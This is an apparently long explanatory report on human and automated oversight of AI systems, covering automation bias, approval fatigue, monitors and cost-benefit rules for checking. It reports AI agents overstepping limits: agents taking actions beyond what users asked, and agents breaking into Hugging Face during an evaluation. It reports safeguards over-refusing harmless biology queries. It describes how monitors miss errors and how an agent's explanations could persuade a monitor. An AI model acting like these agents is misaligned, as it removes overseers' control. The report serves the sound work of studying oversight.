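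*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on using AI and evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations and planted errors in the other half's recommendations for three of the six cases.

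The doctors given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning after adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the average loss on those cases was 28 points. The trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show whether these doctors would have done better without AI.

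In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each on their own, then showed them an AI tool's answers with its sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Whether the doctors resisted bad advice depended on the sources. When a doctor had been right at first and the tool was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and some of the difference may be because apparently supportive sources turned up on harder questions. But the results fit what Kasneci and Kasneci call "legitimacy laundering", in which citing a document makes a conclusion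 look authoritative even though the document does not justify it.

Automation bias can look rare or common in the same study, depending on which cases one counts. In Chanda's study, doctors gave up a right answer when the tool was wrong in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But in only 48 decisions did the doctor start with a right answer and then get wrong advice, and the rate among those was 35%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction, with harmful effect, in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The tool was wrong only 120 times, so about one in ten of its wrong predictions had this effect. The 0.2% is good for patients, but it mostly reflects the tool's accuracy, so the rate among wrong predictions is more useful for judging the reviewers.

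There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who received the chatbot's output from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the AI's assessments, but it does not show how well they caught its errors.

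Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool for the court reviews described above and tested it with 66 law students. The tool judged whether each legal requirement was met and highlighted the supporting passages in the case file. Students with the tool were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement than those without it. In checking the date of the last payment and whether the creditor had sued in time, students alone were 78% accurate, the tool alone was 86% accurate, and students with the tool were 88% accurate, so the students were evidently correcting some of the tool's mistakes.

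The tool did not help with every kind of defect. Students who used it caught 67% of the defects concerning the debtor's address, compared with 75% for those who did not, a difference of only two cases. The study lasted four hours, which is probably too short for students to become complacent. Its better results may also partly reflect the kind of evidence shown. A highlighted passage can show whether a date appears in a file, but a medical source can be accurate and still not apply to the patient.

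### How often people approve an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so their makers have unusually good records of how people review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

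To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic also had an automated check to promote, which replaces most of these requests. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a live database. The fall within sessions is better evidence of fatigue, because testers worked in the same artificial setting throughout. However, testers with long sessions may differ from those with short ones.

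Poorly designed approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not tell them enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It advises designers to make consequences clearer and not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue.

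Reducing the number of approval requests does not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked. One group decided separately whether to approve each action. Another group first set rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never".

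The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the second group let through 60% of the overreaching actions, compared with about 40% in the first. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked, and these approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. An 18-action day is too short for much fatigue, so some of these people probably did not recognise the overreach or did not mind it.

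### What Article 14 requires and whether reviewers can do it

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer summarises it, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- remain alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

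The article requires these abilities, so merely having a person present does not satisfy it. Bauer notes that the European Commission takes the same view in draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. A high-risk system stays in that category if its human reviewer cannot actually overturn its output. But it is much easier for a regulator to confirm that a company assigned and trained an overseer than to find out whether that person would notice an error.

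Htin objects that laws like this can make people responsible for failures they had no real chance of preventing. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Arizona failed to classify a pedestrian correctly and killed her. Uber reached a civil settlement with her family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. People also blame social workers who use predictive tools, whether for ignoring the data when they override the tool and a child is hurt or for following the tool when it discriminates.

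Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Their answer is to treat it as something an organisation must design and evaluate, by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The overseer needs suitable knowledge and motivation, tools that reveal problems, and an employer that provides time and clear responsibilities. Li and colleagues similarly hold that whoever signs off needs the evidence, time and powers to do so. These conditions suggest some practical tests:

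| What the reviewer needs | How an organisation could test it |
| --- | --- |
| Time | Compare the minutes a proper check takes with the minutes available; look for approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the request |
| Expertise | Plant realistic errors and count how many the reviewer catches |
| Evidence | Confirm that the reviewer can see the consequences of an action and consult sources other than the AI's own account |
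| Authority | Have the reviewer reject a proposal or stop the system in a drill, and see whether it stays stopped |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends several measurements, including how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors. The testers block the planted actions before they take effect. If approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy states.

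Planted errors are probably the most informative of these tests, because a low rejection rate alone could mean either a careless reviewer or a good system. They need a reasonably large sample. A reviewer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 72%.

These tests answer the objection where an organisation can fix the problems they reveal, but in some tasks there is nothing it can fix. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot confirm its findings by examining the scans more closely. Htin would therefore put more of the legal burden on developers and deployers. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do and train staff on the system's failures. If a system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer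 negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised risk standard.

### AI systems that check AI

An AI checker doesn't get tired, and adding a second one costs little compared with hiring a person. But the two AI checkers may miss the same errors, like the overlapping filters described earlier.

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of errors get past both. If the second instead misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. The company in the earlier example, with 2,000 errors a month, would then miss 100 errors instead of 20. To measure this overlap, an organisation has to run both checkers on the same errors and count how many both miss.

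Anthropic's experiment makes this possible for a person and an AI checker, because the automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands as the testers. The published totals give the whole overlap:

| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

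The AI check caught 89% of the commands and missed 116. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands it caught but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their misses had been independent of the AI check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, but they caught only six, leaving 110 that both missed. The commands that were hard for the AI check were evidently harder for people too.

Two AI models may have even more in common. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A model that would have made the same mistake seems a poor choice to catch it. But judging an answer differs from producing one,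 so the 60% is not the share of one model's errors that another would miss as a reviewer.

Using a different model does not help if the necessary evidence is missing. Li and colleagues prove this for a simple situation in which two runs of a system leave identical records but only one has drifted from its goal. No monitor that reads only the record can classify both runs correctly, and adding more monitors of the same record does not change this. A monitor that can search a legal database is more likely to expose an invented case in a legal memo than five monitors that only reread the memo.

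A checker can also be more accurate with less information. Anthropic's automated check sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to talk it into a bad decision. The check was less accurate on a test of overreaching actions when it also saw those explanations and the results of the agent's actions. Human reviewers could similarly guard against anchoring by forming a judgement before they read the AI's reasons.

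Automated checks also raise false alarms. Anthropic's earlier version applied a fast filter to each action, then examined the flagged actions more carefully. The filter alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test included only 52 overreaching actions, so the miss rates are rough.

Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions, which may be sensible when a tired person would have to handle those interruptions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) presents a model in which each request reduces the reviewer's attention, so sending the reviewer everything is less safe than sending a selection. The model uses real scored data on agents' actions but no experiment on people. The decline among Anthropic's testers supports its main assumption.

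False alarms are a bigger problem in legal citation checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, since superseded, found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about four in ten of its flags were correct. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), AI checkers reliably find cases that do not exist but do not reliably find real cases that a brief misrepresents. A lawyer can therefore use such a tool to catch invented cases, but still has to read the real ones.

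Automated checks can also help a person decide where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. These doctors still made the decisions, but the warning gave them a reason to look harder at particular cases. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), though the trial can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the general accuracy figure.

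## Harm that checking itself can cause

In the trial of traffic-light warnings, half the cases contained planted errors, so a warning had a fair chance of being right. Serious misuse of a public AI service is much rarer, so most warnings about it can be false. Checking can also harm people other than the users a monitor wrongly flags. People who could benefit from a system lose out while they wait for it, and reviewers can become exhausted or distressed. Other people may drop their own precautions because they trust that somebody has checked. Testing can also cause damage directly, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Checkers' logs can expose private information.

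### False alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 interactions with an AI service is harmful. An automated monitor catches 90% of the harmful interactions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A million interactions then give these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

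Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. The monitor classifies 99% of interactions correctly, but harmless interactions are so common that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the harmful ones. If staff spent five minutes on each alert, they would need about 840 hours to find 90 harmful interactions. Dismissing so many false alerts would also make the approval fatigue described earlier more likely.

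Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful interactions, 99% of its alerts would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.05%, however, would reduce false alerts to about 500, and roughly one alert in seven would be real.

One deployed safeguard has reached that rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that stop its models from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 0.38 percentage points to the share of harmless queries refused. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer version refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or about 500 per million. Like the two-stage check on Claude Code's actions, the newer version uses a fast filter and sends anything it flags to a stronger classifier, which in this case reads the question and the answer together.

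But some users can face much higher rates than the average. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5, because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but someone asking what a blood test meant would have triggered them almost every time.

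Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut these biology diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the filter. It still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic plans to give them access through a separate programme for trusted users.

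Safeguards can also lower performance on ordinary technical work. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that a later model, Fable 5.1, scored 55.8% on a test of command-line tasks with its public safeguards and 60.9% with the looser safeguards for trusted users. Some of that five-point gap may come from tasks the safeguards are meant to block.

A user whose query is diverted gets a weaker answer, but a false alarm can do far more damage when it triggers a penalty. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's groin infection because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse material, and the company closed his account. He lost his emails, family photos and phone number. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to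 restore the account.

Google had people review such flags, but that was not enough because reviewers could not tell from the photo alone why he had taken it. He needed an appeal to someone who would consider the medical records and police findings and had the power to reopen the account. A company can also limit the damage by delaying irreversible penalties, such as deleting data, until the appeal is over.

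### Delay

Anthropic chose a crude biology filter partly because refining it first would, by its estimate, have delayed the model's release to everyone by weeks or months. If a system prevents deaths or injuries, people can be killed or hurt during such a delay.

The best-known version of this argument concerns self-driving cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares early and late introduction in the United States. These are two of its 500 scenarios:

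| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Self-driving cars cover 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

When introduced early, the cars improve with experience and become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

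Very little of the benefit comes from the first, slightly safer cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had covered 1% of the miles, they would have saved about 37 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer and covered half the miles would have saved more than 16,000. The early scenario saves more lives mainly because people start switching 20 years sooner to cars that later become very good. If the cars stopped improving, or a bad crash turned the public against them, most of the gain would disappear.

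Kalra acknowledged the second possibility. She thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (Her husband ran a self-driving company, Nuro, when RAND published the study. RAND discloses this and states that he had no influence on it.)

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, reply that nobody can tell early on whether automated cars are "better than average". American drivers covered about 74 million miles per death, while each robotaxi company then had perhaps one to three million miles. They also object that early release makes today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. Even a fall in total deaths might be unacceptable if more pedestrians died. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, a bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before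 anyone withdrew it.

Waymo's driverless taxis in several American cities had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over that distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93% and those that injured cyclists 86%, so the overall improvement did not come at the expense of either group.

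These are the company's own calculations, and critics have questioned them. In Bloomberg, Zipper (2026) doubted that robotaxis were already making roads safer. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that Waymo must report every serious crash and that anyone can download the data. The writer, whose wife works for Waymo's sister company Google, also answers the objection that an empty taxi has nobody in it to injure. He points out that airbags go off in empty cars too, and that crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injuries.

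Deaths are still too rare to settle the question. The Argument uses a national average of roughly one death per 80 million miles, at which human drivers would have had about 3.4 deaths over Waymo's distance. The result would depend heavily on how one counted deaths in crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped, so the figures are weak evidence about driving on country roads or in snow.

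The fear that a whole fleet could share one fault has also proved realistic, though so far without a disaster. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports a recall in June after several Waymo cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites. The other recalled cars posed the same risk at similar closures.

Further delaying a system with Waymo's injury record seems to harm people's health. Keeping these cars off the road until mid-2026 would have led to about 55 more serious crashes if average human drivers had covered the same miles. The number would be lower if some passengers would otherwise have taken a train.

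But this is weak evidence for releasing cars that are only 10% safer, because Waymo's good record may be partly a result of the checking that delayed its rollout. Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025), which criticises the argument from lives saved, credits Waymo with an unusually slow and deliberate rollout. A car from its competitor Cruise dragged a pedestrian down a street, and Cruise's driverless programme effectively ended after the crash.

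Developers can shorten the wait without dropping the checks by releasing a system first where the evidence for it is strongest, as Waymo did city by city. Anthropic did something similar when it kept biology closed but released Fable 5 for other subjects.

### Strain on the people who check

Supervising AI tools is tiring in a different way from ordinary overwork. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of "brain fry", its term for acute mental fatigue from overseeing more than a person can keep in mind. About 14% of American workers were affected. They made 39% more major errors, and 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% of other workers. Productivity began to fall when people used three or more AI tools at once.

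The newsletter's author advises BCG. The comparison also doesn't prove that fatigue caused the errors, since a heavy workload could cause both. The problem is still believable, because supervising agents takes so much time. According to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, managing one AI agent takes three to four hours a week, about as long as managing an employee. At that rate, managing ten agents would take the whole working week.

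Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* describes New Zealand organisations where expert reviewers were burning out and leaving. The person drafting a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but with AI the drafter does less than 20%. A 50-page report takes up to half an hour to generate and hours to correct, and overloaded reviewers sometimes let problems pass. These accounts come from an industry panel and conversations with firms, so they don't show how common the problem is.

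Support from managers may help. In the BCG study, workers whose managers answered questions about AI had 15% less mental fatigue. A more direct remedy is to slow the tools down. One reader of the newsletter, who had approved thousands of tasks for an AI agent, noticed that their decisions late at night were no longer good. They then limited the agent's output to what one person could review.

#### Disturbing material

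Content moderators decide whether posts and images break a platform's rules, often within 10 to 30 seconds. Some of what they see is violent or shows child abuse. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company and found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress. An earlier anonymous online survey found 34.6%, but distressed moderators may have been more likely to respond. The newer survey is less prone to this bias because about 80% of the workforce took part.

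Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it less often. This suggests that the material causes the harm, but moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, so those who were already unwell may have counted more material as distressing. However, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

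Red-teamers have to provoke harmful output as well as read it. A tester may spend hours writing as a white supremacist to find out whether a model will produce racist material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that acting out harm can cause guilt and shame that seeing it would not. It cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. They showed less stress when she communicated only by text.

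Some red-teamers report nightmares, intrusive thoughts and persistent guilt. Pendse and colleagues do not estimate how many. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about the work. The reasons for protecting red-teamers are these reports and the fact that their work resembles content moderation.

Blurring images or removing their colour is an obvious way to protect moderators, but it has done poorly in experiments. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) had 309 people judge 32 images, most of them disturbing. A random third saw the images blurred, a third in grey and a third unchanged. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and unwanted memories of the images were about equally common. People who saw blurred images tried hard to imagine what was missing. In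 a second study, 365 people chose their own format, and the modified images again had no clear benefit.

Nearly all of these participants did a simulated job for about half an hour, so the result may not hold for people who do it for months. In an earlier trial with working moderators, showing images in grey improved positive mood, while blurring them reduced it. The evidence for counselling is also mixed. Moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but their general distress was not significantly lower.

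Reducing exposure looks more promising. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing material weekly or monthly were hardly worse off than those who saw it less often. An employer could therefore rotate the worst material so that nobody sees it daily, although more people would then see some of it. More accurate filters would also leave fewer images for people to judge.

### False assurance

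Someone who knows that another person has checked a system may check it less carefully. Suppose a careful buyer working alone catches 80% of a product's faults. If a certifier examines the product first and catches half of the faults, and the buyer then catches only 60% of the rest, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the faults get through, the same as without the certifier. If the buyer catches less than 60% of the rest, more faults get through than without the certifier.

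Laboratory evidence shows that people can relax in this way. In 2023, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues in Berlin published an experiment in which 42 people searched for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The people working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same defects. Both groups looked over almost all of each board, so the people who followed the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw.

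Certificates can mislead people in practice, as they did with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system, and the implants carried a CE mark. In 2010 French inspectors found that the company had been filling them with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants. TÜV Rheinland had examined procedures and documents during announced visits but had not tested the implants.

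Surgeons evidently relied on the mark, but they might not have tested the silicone even without it. The case is therefore clearer evidence of misplaced trust than of anyone dropping a precaution.

The evidence about AI certificates is thin, partly because few exist. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody can compare how deployers behave with and without a CE mark. A named human reviewer could have the same effect as a certificate. Tate and Yang warn that when overloaded experts resign, their employers may replace them with junior staff who trust AI output more and sign it off quickly. Colleagues who see only the signature would not notice that the review had become less careful.

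Koopman and Widen describe a related problem, which they call a risk subsidy. A manufacturer adds automatic emergency braking to a car, then adds a self-driving feature that makes the car more dangerous. The car still has fewer crashes than the average older vehicle, so the harm doesn't show in its overall crash figure. They cite an analysis in which early users of one such feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off. A buyer who sees only a favourable safety rating has no reason to leave the feature off.

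A certifier can reduce false assurance by stating on the certificate what it did not examine and what the deployer still has to check. EU law now requires certifiers of medical devices to make some unannounced visits. Within an organisation, a second reviewer can judge the work before seeing the first reviewer's verdict. This would remove the marks that may have made participants in Cymek's study less attentive.

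## Deciding how much checking is enough

A factory that buys parts can test each one on arrival, or fit them untested and repair the products that fail. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this choice in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the factory should divide the cost of testing one part by the cost of repairing a product with a bad part in it. It should test every part if the share of bad parts is above that ratio, and none if the share is below it.

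### The break-even rule

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, but the company tested every circuit and lost about $0.30 on each, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 of them. A department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so checking every transaction was cheapest.

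The best choice is to test every part or none, because each part has the same chance of being bad. If testing one is worth the money, so is testing the next. Deming objected to acceptance sampling, in which inspectors test a few parts and accept or reject the whole batch. Baudin (2017) quotes him as saying that the method guarantees "some customers will get defective products".

The same reasoning applies to an AI system's outputs. A check is worth making if

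error rate × loss per error > cost of the check

The loss is the extra cost of finding the error late, since somebody has to correct it in either case. This version assumes that the check catches every error. Human reviewers don't, so the left side has to be multiplied by the detection rate:

detection rate × error rate × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose a review costs $10 and an error that gets through costs $2,000. A review that catches every error saves money if more than 0.5% of outputs are wrong. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the break-even rate rises to about 0.7%. If the reviewer also wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs, and each false alarm costs $50 to sort out, the average cost of a review rises to about $11 and the break-even rate to almost 0.8%.

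The company can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the first review costs $10 and prevents an average loss of $14. A second $10 review that catches 70% of the remaining errors prevents only another $4.20, and less if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, so the company should pay for only one review. It will still lose an average of $6 per output. With 100,000 outputs a month, that is 300 missed errors and $600,000 of harm, which the company should budget for.

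### Where the rule breaks down

#### When nobody knows the error rate

Deming's rule requires a stable process. A factory that has stopped routine testing should still inspect enough parts to know whether the supplier's quality has changed. AI systems are often less stable than a parts supplier, because developers update the models and users bring new kinds of work.

A $10 review that could prevent a $2,000 loss isn't worth making if the rate of errors the reviewer can catch is below 0.5%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low takes 600 reviews without an error, since 3/600 is 0.5%, and those reviews cost $6,000. In general, the number of reviews needed is three times the loss divided by the cost of a review, so together they always cost three times the loss from a single error. The company can afford that when an error costs $2,000. If an error could cost $100 million,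 the company would have to spend $300 million on reviews to show that it could do without them, and start again after a major update.

#### When the loss is catastrophic or permanent

Suppose an AI agent's action has between a one in 10 million and a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage. A perfect check of that action is then worth between $100 and $100,000. Testing can rarely narrow such a range of probabilities by much, so weighing the cost of a check against the expected damage it prevents gives no usable answer.

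The average cost can also be the wrong measure. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $2,000, but only the first can bankrupt the company. For some losses, such as a death, no amount of money would restore the victim.

#### When other people bear the loss

If the company pays only $200 of each $2,000 loss, its own break-even rate rises from 0.7% to 7%. At error rates between these two, reviewing the outputs would prevent more harm than it costs, but the company would save money by skipping it. The lawyer who files an unread memo and leaves the court to find the invented cases is in this position.

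### What the law counts as enough

British safety law deals with this last problem by counting harm to workers and the public, regardless of who would pay for it. Companies must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about securing the roof of a mine roadway. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, presumes that a company will adopt a safety measure unless the company shows that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says that spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate.

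UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft of HSE guidance held by an association of pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. A company may skip a measure only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is greater than 1, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* makes it larger for greater risks. So the law can require a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject. *ALARP* sets out to reconcile the legal requirement with cost-benefit analysis. With an illustrative factor of 3, the break-even rate for the $10 review would fall from 0.7% to about 0.24%.

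A company also can't use such a calculation to avoid established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. For example, if two people normally check a prescription, a hospital couldn't drop one of them just because an AI tool had made the second check look expensive.

American courts often judge negligence by the Hand formula, named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

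B < P × L

This is close to the break-even rule, except that L includes other people's losses. Htin argues that AI makes both sides hard to estimate. B is undefined when nobody knows how much checking would have prevented the harm, and courts may then conclude from the accident itself that the company took too little care. P is unknown partly because companies keep records of failures in internal logs or behind confidentiality agreements. Htin proposes that deployers report major failures and near misses to a central database. Insurers could also supply some of the numbers, since they see many companies' accidents. If a check lowers the premium by more than it costs, the company has a reason to pay for it.

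Htin also invokes the principle of the cheapest cost avoider, which makes the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost liable for it. A developer pays once to make a model's errors easier to see, while thousands of deployers would each have to pay for extra review. This argument works where the developer can fix the problem, but only the deployer may know that a particular letter goes to a patient or that a payment can't be recalled.

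Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system overall, so low overall risk doesn't make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. The Act gives no formula or figure for acceptable risk.

The table applies each test to a $10 review that catches 70% of errors, where 0.4% of outputs are wrong and each missed error causes a minor injury valued at $2,000. Each review prevents an average of $5.60 of harm.

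| Test | What it means for the deployer |
| --- | --- |
| Break-even rule | Skip the review, because it costs more than it prevents |
| Hand formula | Skipping the review is not negligent, if a court accepts these numbers |
| ALARP | Do the review, unless a cost of 1.8 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate |
| Article 9(5) | No numerical answer; the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the deployer must carry out the oversight that the Act requires |

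ALARP covers health and safety, so it would not apply if the error were only a wrong invoice. A deployer that wants one procedure for all four could count everybody's losses, keep any check that is standard in its field, and write down why it decided further checks weren't worth making.

### Why companies may deploy systems they cannot check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model what happens as AI makes work cheap to produce but not cheap to check. They compare two costs for every task:

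cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power and knowledge

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was right, which is milliseconds for a program that won't run and years for a venture capital investment. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost. Experience lowers the second cost only if experts' speed rises faster than their wages.

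A company automates a task if a machine can do it for less than a human's wage. It can afford to verify the result if verification costs less than the budget it sets for that purpose. These two thresholds divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

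As computing gets cheaper, AI can do more tasks at low cost, which moves them from the bottom row to the top. Cheaper computing doesn't by itself make those tasks easier to check, so they don't move from right to left, and the runaway risk zone grows. In corporate strategy, for example, an AI system can produce a persuasive plan for almost nothing, but it may take years to find out that the plan was bad.

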